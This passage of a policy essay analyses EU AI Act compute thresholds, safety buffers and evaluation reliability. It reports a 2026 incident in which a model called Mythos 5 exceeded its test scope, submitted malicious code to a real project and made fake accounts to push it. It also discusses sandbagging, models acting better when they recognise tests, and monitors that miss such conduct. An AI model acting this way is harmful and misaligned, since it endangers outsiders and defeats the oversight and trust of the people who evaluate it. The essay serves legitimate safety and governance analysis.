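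The elicitation gap undermines a claim of harmlessness only if closing it could lift the measured score to the danger level. If any gap were enough, even GPT-2, which nobody seriously considers dangerous, could not be exempted. A developer doesn't need to know exactly what its model could do, as long as it can show that no plausible improvement would raise the model to the danger level. Davidson and colleagues call the margin left for such improvement a safety buffer. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and treated a danger threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks.

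Suppose a regulator decides that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 70% of a set of proxy tasks. After thorough testing, model A completes 35% and model B 52%. Suppose also that a tenfold increase in training compute adds 11 percentage points, as in the earlier example of a forecast. A later technique with a compute-equivalent gain of G then adds 11 × log₁₀(G) points:

| Later improvement | Points added | Model A | Model B |
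|---|---|---|---|
| One technique, gain of 5 | 8 | 43% | 60% |
| One technique, gain of 20 | 14 | 49% | 66% |
| Both, if their gains multiply | 22 | 57% | 74% |

Model A stays well below 70% in every case, but Model B does so only if the two techniques fall short of their full combined effect. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combined techniques usually do fall short, but they had too little data to be sure.

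The margin also has to be large enough to cover measurement error. If the test had 100 independent tasks, model B's true score could be as high as about 62%, and one technique that added 20 points would take it past the limit. Model A would still reach only about 66% with both techniques.

This answers the Singapore judgement well for a model like A but poorly for a model like B. Even for A, it works only if the allowance is large enough, and past gains are an unreliable guide to how large it should be. An allowance based on METR's eight points would have been too small once models learned to reason at length. Using the largest published estimate would be no better. When Davidson and colleagues applied a formula like the one above to a mathematics benchmark, they got a gain of 1.2 million, and they warned that some of these estimates looked implausibly high.

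Developers have not settled how to allow for later improvements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer only 25% on this point. The developer said it might test more often or adjust its alert threshold if the rate of progress suggested that its "safety buffer" was no longer adequate, but it did not explain which improvements it had assumed or how it had forecast them.

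### Copies that nobody can recall

The allowance can be smaller if the developer keeps the model on its own servers. Suppose new techniques add eight points a year to model B's score. It would reach 60% after one year, 68% after two and 76% after three. A developer that repeats the tests every year would see the score approaching 70% and could restrict the model before it passed that level. The allowance then has to cover only the gains expected before the next test and during the time needed to act.

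If the weights are public, the test after two years would still give a warning, but the developer could do very little about it. The original allowance would have to cover every improvement for as long as people keep copies, and nobody knows how long that is.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains why more testing before release doesn't solve this. A large, skilled team can match lone terrorists, because it probably has more people and can use the same published methods. But attackers will also be able to use future discoveries by the entire machine-learning research community, which the team cannot match. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss was therefore good evidence about what a well-funded attacker could have done in 2025, but weaker evidence about what a much less skilled one might do with the tools available in 2028.

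By the time an old model has been improved, newer models may be more useful to attackers, but many of them will have safeguards that copies of the old model lack. If a downloadable model became dangerous after receiving an exemption, the European Commission could withdraw the exemption and restore the provider's duties, but people would still have their copies.

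## Models and developers that underperform on tests

A safety buffer allows for improvements made after a test, but relying on one still means assuming that the developer wanted a high score and that the model performed as well as it could. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, violates that assumption. A developer may sandbag because a low score can bring an exemption. A model may also perform below its ability, or recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use.

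Ordinary under-elicitation is unintentional. An evaluator who runs gpt-oss at its shortest reasoning setting gets a low score by mistake, and a more careful evaluator can correct it. Extra care helps less when the developer or the model itself is adjusting the model's performance for the test.

### Why a developer might want a bad score

Developers normally want high scores, because customers use them to compare models. An exemption gives providers a reason to want low scores, because a provider whose model looks weak avoids the cost of the extra duties. A provider near the cutoff would need to make its model look only slightly weaker. If the deliberate shortfall were as small as Mistral Large's gap in the proposed European measure, nobody could distinguish it from bad luck. The Commission's "manifestly" test helps because it requires a large gap, which is harder to fake.

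Hobbhahn and colleagues, who designed the measure, foresee that a developer might make the model itself worse at the tests, or test a capable model half-heartedly. They propose several safeguards:

- Developers may not train a model on the test questions, whether to raise its score or to lower it.
- The regulator prescribes the test procedure in detail, including the number of runs and the tools an agent must have, and may supply the software.
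- The regulator may keep some test questions hidden from developers.
- If the regulator gets a substantially better result with the methods the developer said it used, the regulator's result counts.

They also rely on reputation, since a low score on a well-known benchmark makes a model look bad to customers. This is a reasonable deterrent to underperforming on general benchmarks but a poor one for dangerous-capability evaluations. Hardly any customer chooses a model for its knowledge of pathogens, so a low score does the developer no harm and may even be good publicity. Reputation also matters less when the provider submits its scores in confidence, although the Commission can compare them with the provider's advertising.

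A prescribed procedure works best for question-and-answer benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues concede that a developer could more easily hold back in tests where the model works as an agent, which include most serious tests of cyberattack ability. They also designed the procedure to compare models rather than to find the most that each can do, so a provider could follow it exactly and still show very little about what its model cannot do.

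Letting the regulator's result take precedence is the most valuable of these safeguards, because it makes submitting a false score risky. Suppose a false score saves a provider $2 million a year for three years, or $6 million in total, and the penalty for submitting one is $30 million. The expected penalty exceeds the savings once the regulator catches more than one false score in five, so it wouldn't have to repeat every test. But the condition that the regulator use the same methods as the provider is too narrow when the provider claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability. If the regulator finds that capability with better tools, the claim is false, even if the provider reported its own test honestly.

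Hobbhahn and colleagues leave open whether providers or the regulator should run the tests. There is a good case for involving providers, who know their models best and have versions without safeguards. Outsiders may get lower scores because they have less access. But when a provider tests its own model, the same company decides how hard to try, reports the result and benefits if it is low. In an exemption procedure, a high self-reported score on a dangerous task is therefore quite believable, because it goes against the provider's interest. A low score deserves little weight unless the provider also hands over the full records and gives the regulator enough access to repeat the test.

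### Models that recognise a test

Van der Weij and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *AI Sandbagging* (2024) that language models can selectively underperform on dangerous-capability evaluations.

A model may recognise a test without sandbagging and carry on exactly as before, as Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models ask. The effect of recognition also depends on what the evaluators are measuring. A model that holds back in a capability test appears less able than it is, while a model that is on its guard in a test of whether it will misbehave given the chance appears better behaved than it is. The best public evidence on test recognition in current models concerns behaviour and comes from an accident at AISI.

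### The incident of July 2026

UK AISI tested how well several models could break into simulated networks, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off their cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, after permitted methods had failed, the model submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test, and created fake accounts to press for its approval. The maintainer never accepted the code. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the incident caused no real-world harm.

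Anthropic and AISI published separate investigations on the same day in October 2026. In AISI's, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) first replayed the worst case in a simulation without internet access. They started Mythos 5 just before the attack, with a summary of its work so far, and added between zero and 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of added information. In separate runs, they stopped the model and asked it about the situation.

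With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 replays. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers reworded the question, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in only three models, including Mythos 5. Still, a regulator should not accept a model's answers about what is harmful as evidence of how it will act.

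Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenarios to measure how common the behaviour was. Each put a model in a cybersecurity exercise with a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers counted how often the model then attacked an outsider, and examined its written reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Runs | Attempted to deliver an attack | Main reason given for not doing so |
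|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

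The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because, in 153 of its 200 runs, the model reached the limit on how much text it can handle before the scenario ended. This is ordinary under-elicitation, not deliberate underperformance, and a longer test could correct it.

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but they gave different reasons for not attacking. GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have attacked. OpenAI's next two models in the table attacked in 7% and 32% of runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues think greater capability may partly explain the rise. Opus 5.5 mostly cited the limits of its task, which looks like restraint. That is more reassuring in everyday use, but it does little to support a European exemption case, because a model that declines to attack may still be able to.

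### Why fewer attacks may not mean less risk

Anthropic's newer models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, attacked in at most 1% of runs, compared with 60% for Mythos 5. They were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment (whether a model reliably acts as intended) 45% of the time. The newer models gave that answer far more often.

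Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the drop, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If so, the newer models should also behave better in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that they can't confidently separate this effect from the models recognizing tests more often. If recognition explains the whole drop, the newer models could be as dangerous as Mythos 5 whenever they don't suspect a test.

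A little arithmetic shows how much recognition would have to explain. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test, and attacks at rate a when it doesn't. If it recognises a share r of the tests, then:

Observed attack rate = (1 − r) × a

Mythos 5 recognised 2% of tests (r) and had an observed rate of 60%, so its underlying rate (a) is about 61%. A newer model with the same underlying rate would show a rate of about 6% if it recognised 90% of tests. It would have to recognise about 99.5% to match the 0.3% of Mythos 5.1. So unless the newer models recognised almost every test, they did improve.

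That argument is inconclusive because a model doesn't always mention its suspicions. In its report on the release of Mythos 5, Anthropic described the model's test recognition as significant and "not always verbalized". The scenarios also shared a design and a simulator, so a model that recognised one might well recognise nearly all of them. The most likely explanation is that training and recognition both contributed, but these results can't show how much each did.

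Test recognition is still increasing in Anthropic's models. The company analysed its own behavioural tests and found that recognition shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post on LessWrong, Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how recognition changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A regulator needs that estimate more than the percentages, because a model that recognises every test but behaves the same poses no problem for testers.

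A model's suspicions about a test could skew its results in either direction. It may behave better than usual if it suspects that its conduct is being tested, or worse if it thinks its surroundings are fake and sees nobody to harm. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its attack rate of 32% may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet.

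Järviniemi and colleagues nonetheless recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even if the model writes that nothing is real. The July incident is a good argument for this, because Mythos 5 wrongly described the maintainer as part of the exercise. When the researchers later asked it whether the maintainer was real, it gave many poor reasons for doubt. In 12% of its answers, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a synthetic environment, although Anthropic had released it in 2026.

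Good and bad results therefore deserve different weight. An attack in a simulation shows that the model will attack under some conditions, which can include a mistaken belief that nobody in the scenario is real. A run without an attack shows restraint only in situations the model sees the same way. UK AISI gave the same warning about an earlier result, in which two other Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. The institute called this result encouraging but could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they recognised the tests.

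### A hundred clean results from one disposition

Test recognition also affects how much evidence repeated trials provide. The formulas for clean trials assume that each trial gives a risky model an independent chance to fail. If one disposition governs the model's behaviour in every test, a hundred clean results may provide little more information than one.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being risky, that acceptable models never fail, and that risky ones fail each test 5% of the time. A risky model then has only a 0.6% chance of passing 100 tests. Now suppose that one risky model in ten recognises every test and passes them all. If q is the share of risky models with this disposition and p is the failure rate of the rest, then:

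Chance that a risky model passes n tests = q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^n

The second term shrinks as the number of tests grows, but the first stays where it is.

| Clean tests | Chance the model is risky, if no model recognises tests | Chance the model is risky, if one risky model in ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.4% | 21.5% |
| 100 | 0.25% | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 4.1% |

The first hundred tests are worth running in either case, because they expose nearly all the risky models that don't recognise tests. The next 900 lower the chance that a passing model is risky by only 0.2 percentage points, because almost all the risky models still passing would pass any number of tests. If three in ten risky models were like this, that chance could never fall below about 11%.

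The developer can't estimate q from its own clean results, since they would look the same whether the model was harmless or only behaved harmlessly in tests. Using a variety of tests doesn't help much if the model recognises them all. Clean results in biology, cybersecurity and sabotage all depend on the assumption that the model behaves normally in tests, so they aren't three independent reasons for confidence.

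### When a low score is still believable

Not every low score is suspect. To sandbag on a capability test, a model has to recognise the test, have some reason to do badly, and underperform convincingly. A weak model may be unable to do this and have no reason to try. Possible sandbagging would be an absurd reason to reject a case that GPT-2 poses no elevated risk.

Even a strong model may have no motive to underperform on tests. Mythos 5 got into trouble by trying too hard to solve its challenge. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that its training had favoured completing tasks, though they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. A model inclined to complete tasks is more likely to break the rules of a capability test than to fail it on purpose. The incident is therefore a stronger reason to distrust good behaviour in tests than to distrust low capability scores. This matters for an exemption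 because a provider that argues its model could not carry out an attack relies on capability scores, while one that argues its model would not escape human control relies at least partly on behaviour.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's own models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to act without being noticed. But its list of limitations includes the possibility that the models have stronger covert capabilities, and more often recognize that they are being tested, than the company believes.

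Recent public research suggests that evaluators can catch some deliberate underperformance, but not yet reliably. Some checks raise confidence, especially when they don't all depend on how the model behaves in tests it can recognise. Tests built from real conversations, as in OpenAI's study of simulated deployment, are much harder for a model to recognise, so it has less opportunity to behave differently during them. Outside review also helps. AISI and Anthropic let a small number of researchers at each organisation read the unredacted records of the incident, and AISI is sharing them with METR for an independent review.

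Those records include the models' written reasoning, which was crucial to AISI's analysis but can mislead a reviewer. After a similar incident, Anthropic concluded that its automated monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

A provider of an old, weak model can also point to the model's history. People have had copies of Llama 3.1 405B since 2024, and if it were far better at breaking into computers than its scores suggest, some of them would probably have noticed. A new model has no such history. If low scores are the only evidence that it is weak, its provider can't answer a suspicion of sandbagging by saying it is too weak to sandbag. The compute threshold makes the suspicion harder to answer, because a regulator has some reason to expect a model trained with that much computation to be capable.

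## Proposals to raise the threshold for a whole class of models

A provider that contests its classification has to answer doubts like these about its own model. A higher threshold would spare many providers from having to do so. If the European Commission raised the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, models in between would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, whether or not anyone had tested them. The AI Act would still cover any of them that matched the most advanced models, but the Commission would have to find those models and make the case itself. Raising the threshold would therefore move the burden of proof from providers to the Commission without establishing that the models are harmless.

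### The case for 10^26

Bertuzzi points out that the current threshold dates from 2023. It was then about half the training compute of GPT-4, the leading model for most of that year. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The current threshold is one-fiftieth of that, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would be one-fifth. Supporters of the change can fairly say that they want to return the threshold to near its original level relative to the leading models.

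In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, Microsoft wanted the Commission to raise the compute threshold to 10^26, ideally before the duties began to apply in August 2025. Its German subsidiary sent the three-page paper to Germany's economy ministry on 23 June 2025, according to the company's entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). Microsoft calls the threshold too blunt because it covers less capable models than the law originally intended. The company wants to keep using compute for now. It considers the amounts of training data and investment worse proxies, and notes that developers have to track compute anyway to work out energy consumption.

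The paper names no harmless model above the threshold and cites no test of one. Weak models above it are easy to find. Inflection-2, for example, is not among the most advanced models of 2026. But Microsoft's complaint is about capability, and a model that is far from the best can still help someone do harm.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold for a different reason, to ease the burden on local firms. Most of the relief would go to non-European firms. Epoch AI lists 23 models with estimated compute between the two thresholds, and only Mistral Large and Mistral Large 2 are European.

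Bertuzzi also reported that experts including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. Providers can already contest a classification, so the experts presumably want a stronger or clearer mechanism. Their position is more cautious than the French and German one, because providers would still need to present evidence about a model to rebut its classification.

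Some critics would rather drop the single compute threshold than raise it. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from a Brussels think tank, criticises thresholds that measure only one quantity. In *BSA Submits Comments on EU Commission's GPAI Guidelines*, Pollet (2025) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, dismissed the "rigid, computing-based threshold" and objected that it would need constant revision. The objection about revision applies to 10^26 as much as to 10^25. A company planning a training run a year ahead may prefer a threshold that is too low to one that keeps changing.

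### What the Commission must do, and what it has done

Article 51(3) of the Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it "to reflect the state of the art", but the Commission decides when an amendment is necessary. It would make the change by delegated act, a rule that it adopts itself and that the European Parliament or the member states can veto.

The Commission could drop the presumption for dozens of models because the state of the art had advanced, and the paragraph does not require it to show that those models are harmless. A provider, by contrast, has to substantiate its case for a single model.

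The paragraph gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples, without specifying whether either should raise or lower the threshold. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because 10^25 FLOP comes within reach of more companies, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can get more capability out of the same compute.

The Commission has moved slowly. It planned to brief EU countries on the update in September 2025, and preferred to keep it separate from the wider simplification of EU digital rules. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre released a study of compute thresholds, one of six by outside experts. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. In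 April the Commission still had not committed to an update. The simplification law, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July and left the threshold at 10^25. It was unchanged when Verfassungsblog (2026) discussed it in September. No draft delegated act appears to be public as of early December 2026.

According to LexisNexis, the Commission gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, though it is unclear whether that rules out work on them this year. This priority is awkward because the Commission relies on such criteria to designate a dangerous model below the compute threshold, and it would need them more if the threshold rose.

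### How many models each line catches

Epoch AI's public list includes 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, 25 of which have numerical estimates. Of those 25, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would have lifted the presumption from the other 23, including GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 405B. The list stops at about mid-2025, so it can't show how many models are above either threshold today.

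Even that count is uncertain. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP for Opus 4, so the model whose biological risk Anthropic could not rule out might have been above or below the proposed threshold. When Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Developers know more about their own compute, but Verfassungsblog doubts that many companies outside the frontier can confidently tell whether they have crossed the current threshold.

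The forecasts all show the number of models above compute thresholds rising. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The projections for 2030 range from 61 to 528, and they are more sensitive to the total number of models released each year than to investment. These figures cover only notable models and count all versions built on one training run as a single model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the current threshold by the end of 2028.

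So raising the threshold to 10^26 would bring relief for a few years at most. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold per year. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the threshold offsets about 17 months of growth, and the same campaign could then begin for 10^27.

### Why clean results for some models don't clear the rest

Justifying the higher threshold by the evidence, and not only by the workload, requires the broader kind of claim, about all models in a range. Suppose 60 models lie between the current and proposed thresholds. Evaluators pick 20 at random, test them with a method that never misses a risky model, and find nothing. If six of the 60 were risky, there would be an 8% chance that the sample included none of them. If seven were risky, the chance would fall below 5%. The evaluators could therefore be 95% confident that no more than six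 of the 40 untested models were risky.

Real evidence would be weaker than this, because tests miss some risks and the tested models aren't a random sample. Public results cover models that developers chose to test or that outsiders could access, and these may differ from the rest in ways that affect risk.

Evaluators could test all 60 models, but the rule would also apply to later ones. If all 23 models in this range on Epoch AI's list passed perfect tests, and later models resembled them, up to 12% of the later models could still be risky. Bringing that limit below 5% would take 59 models that all passed, more than twice as many as the list has.

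In any case, some results for models in this range raise concern. Anthropic measured uplift for Claude Sonnet 4, and Brent and McKelvey got laboratory guidance from Llama 3.1 405B. Neither finding shows that the model is dangerous, but a regulator could hardly claim that the whole class had passed.

Training compute is also a poor guide to capability. Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below even the current threshold. It still scored well above Llama 3.1 405B, which took almost five times as much compute, on Hobbhahn and colleagues' measure of general capability. If a few models between the current and proposed thresholds were as capable for their compute, an average for the class could be meaningless.

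Developers are also finding ways to get more capability from less compute. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) names distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Bertuzzi warned in *Inside the EU’s headache to designate AI models ‘with systemic risk’* (February 2025) that such advances were undermining the compute test before the rules had taken effect.

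The effect of a higher threshold also depends on how regulators count compute. Microsoft's paper proposes excluding the compute used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model), arguing that developers can't isolate the compute behind the portion they end up using. That is a fair practical point, but distilled models learn from such data. Excluding it would lower their official totals, so a tenfold increase in the threshold, to 10^26, would exempt more models than the increase alone suggests.

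### Further behind, yet more capable

New models trained with 10^25 FLOP can get better each year while falling further behind the frontier. Suppose that frontier compute grows fivefold a year and that better algorithms let developers get three times as much from the same compute each year. The threefold gain is within Epoch AI's range of 1.8 to 5.3 for algorithmic progress. As in the earlier forecast, each tenfold increase in compute adds 11 points on a benchmark. A new model trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 40 in the first year, when the frontier is at 2 × 10^25.

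| Years later | Frontier compute (FLOP) | New frontier model | New model at 10^25 FLOP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10^25 | 43 | 40 | 3 |
| 1 | 10^26 | 56 | 45 | 11 |
| 2 | 5 × 10^26 | 69 | 50 | 19 |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 82 | 56 | 26 |

Better algorithms add about 5.2 points a year (11 × log₁₀(3)) to both kinds of model. Extra compute adds another 7.7 points a year (11 × log₁₀(5)), but only to frontier models.

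Suppose a model becomes materially useful to an attacker at 50 points. At the start, a model at 10^25 FLOP is well below that score and almost level with the best model. Two years later, a model at that compute has reached 50 points but is 19 points behind the best. A provider could present that gap as obvious evidence that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. Supporters of raising the threshold can accurately cite the growing gap, and opponents can accurately cite the rising score.

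The gap depends only on how fast frontier compute grows. The score of the model at 10^25 FLOP depends only on algorithmic progress, which nobody has measured well. At the high end of Epoch AI's range for that progress, the model would pass 50 points after about 15 months, but at the low end it would still be at 48 after three years.

No single threshold can track both trends. The threshold would have to rise fivefold a year, to 1.25 × 10^27 after three years, to stay at the same distance from the frontier. It would have to fall by a factor of three a year, to about 3.7 × 10^23 over the same period, to keep covering models of the same ability.

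OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, scored 80% on the GPQA-diamond science questions without tools, while GPT-4o, trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, scored 44% in the European study. The test conditions differed, and gpt-oss has the advantage of reasoning at length before it answers. Training compute doesn't capture that advantage, which is part of the problem with compute thresholds.

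The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models. This makes a good case under the Act for raising the threshold, but it doesn't show that models below the new threshold are harmless.

### California's yearly review

California's SB 53 already defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 operations. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department does not appear to have published its first report yet. Epoch AI's median forecast is that about 30 models will exceed California's threshold by the time the first report is due.

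The law tells the department to assess recent evidence and developments, so that the definitions reflect technological change, the scientific literature and widely accepted standards. The department must also take into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will apply
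- how simple the definition is to apply
- whether outsiders can verify the result

Most of the listed factors favour a plain compute figure, and none concerns whether the models already covered have turned out to be harmless. The department could consider uplift trials and dangerous-capability evaluations as recent evidence, but it doesn't have to require them. The stated aim of the frontier-model definition is to cover models at the frontier of AI development, so California's review, like the European one, tends to favour relative capability.

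A fixed date is still an improvement on "when necessary", because the department can't put the question off. But the department only advises. Until the legislature changes the definition, no official can exempt a harmless model above the threshold or regulate a dangerous one below it, whereas in Europe the Commission can do both.

### What each mistake costs

A threshold that covers too many models costs companies money. At the earlier figure of $2 million per model per year, duties on 60 models between the two European thresholds would cost providers $120 million a year. The duties would pay for themselves if they prevented one billion-dollar disaster about every eight years across the whole group. Preventing one $100 billion disaster about every 830 years would also be enough, and a serious epidemic could easily exceed that cost. These costs are invented, but they show why a regulator might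 keep duties on a class of models even if nearly all of them are harmless.

The threshold also takes up the regulator's time, which is a better argument for raising it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about one person per model with 33 models to watch, but each person would have roughly three to eight if the number reaches the 103 to 306 forecast for the end of 2028. Catching too many models can therefore make people less safe, because staff who spend their time on harmless models may miss a dangerous one.

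Microsoft adds that a low threshold may discourage safety work, since a developer just below it might skip a small safety modification to avoid crossing it. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the 10^25 threshold after another 2 × 10^23 FLOP of training. Microsoft was mainly worried about small companies that modify other developers' models, and the Commission's later test of one-third of the original compute largely protects them. The original developer still has an incentive to skip the modification, but raising the threshold to 10^26 would only shift that incentive to developers at 9.9 × 10^25.

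Setting the threshold too high can exempt a whole class of risky models at once, rather than just one, because a new training technique or better agent software may improve every model in the range within months. The Commission could lower the threshold again, but that would not recall models that people had already downloaded. The Commission might also be slow to notice the problem, since providers below the threshold would no longer have to notify it because of compute alone.

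### A higher line, separate exemptions or lighter duties

Exempting models one by one fits the evidence best, since each decision concerns a model that evaluators can examine. But it scales badly, because sixty providers would have to prepare files and a small staff would have to check each file for weak elicitation, outdated benchmarks and sandbagging. Raising the threshold is quick and predictable, but it treats Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4.5 the same as Inflection-2.

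Microsoft proposes capability tests as an optional alternative to the compute threshold. Providers would then choose whichever measure exempted their model. A provider with a large, weak model would choose the capability test. One with a small, strong model would stay with the compute threshold, so the law would still miss the efficient models that the threshold already fails to catch.

Lighter duties for models between 10^25 and 10^26 look more promising. Providers in this range could be required only to notify the Commission, test their models without safeguards for a basic set of dangerous capabilities, and report serious incidents. If that cost $500,000 per model instead of $2 million, the 60 providers would save $90 million of the $120 million they spend a year. The Commission would also keep receiving the test results it needs to decide whether a higher threshold is safe, most of which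 it would lose if the threshold were simply raised to 10^26. California has a version of this idea, but it bases the heavier duties on a developer's revenue, which is a poor guide to what a model can do.

A dispute over the EU's code of practice shows why the details of a lighter regime matter. A draft of the code spared providers from repeating safety work on a model derived from one they had already assessed, provided that it scored no higher on any leading benchmark of general capability. Microsoft wanted to require this in only a majority of relevant categories, and suggested six categories. A derived model could then be better at working autonomously and at software engineering, the two skills most useful for a cyberattack, and still meet this condition if it was no better in the other four. Only the draft's other conditions, including one against foreseeable new risks, could then disqualify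 it.

A delegated act can't create a middle tier, because Article 51(3) lets the Commission change only the thresholds, benchmarks and indicators. Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act again, months after finishing the Digital Omnibus. But the Commission could raise the compute threshold and adopt capability benchmarks in one delegated act, covering any model that exceeded either. An efficient model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP would then still have the extra duties if it scored near the frontier, while Inflection-2 would not. A dangerous model below the compute threshold that scored well behind the leaders would be covered only if the Commission designated it.
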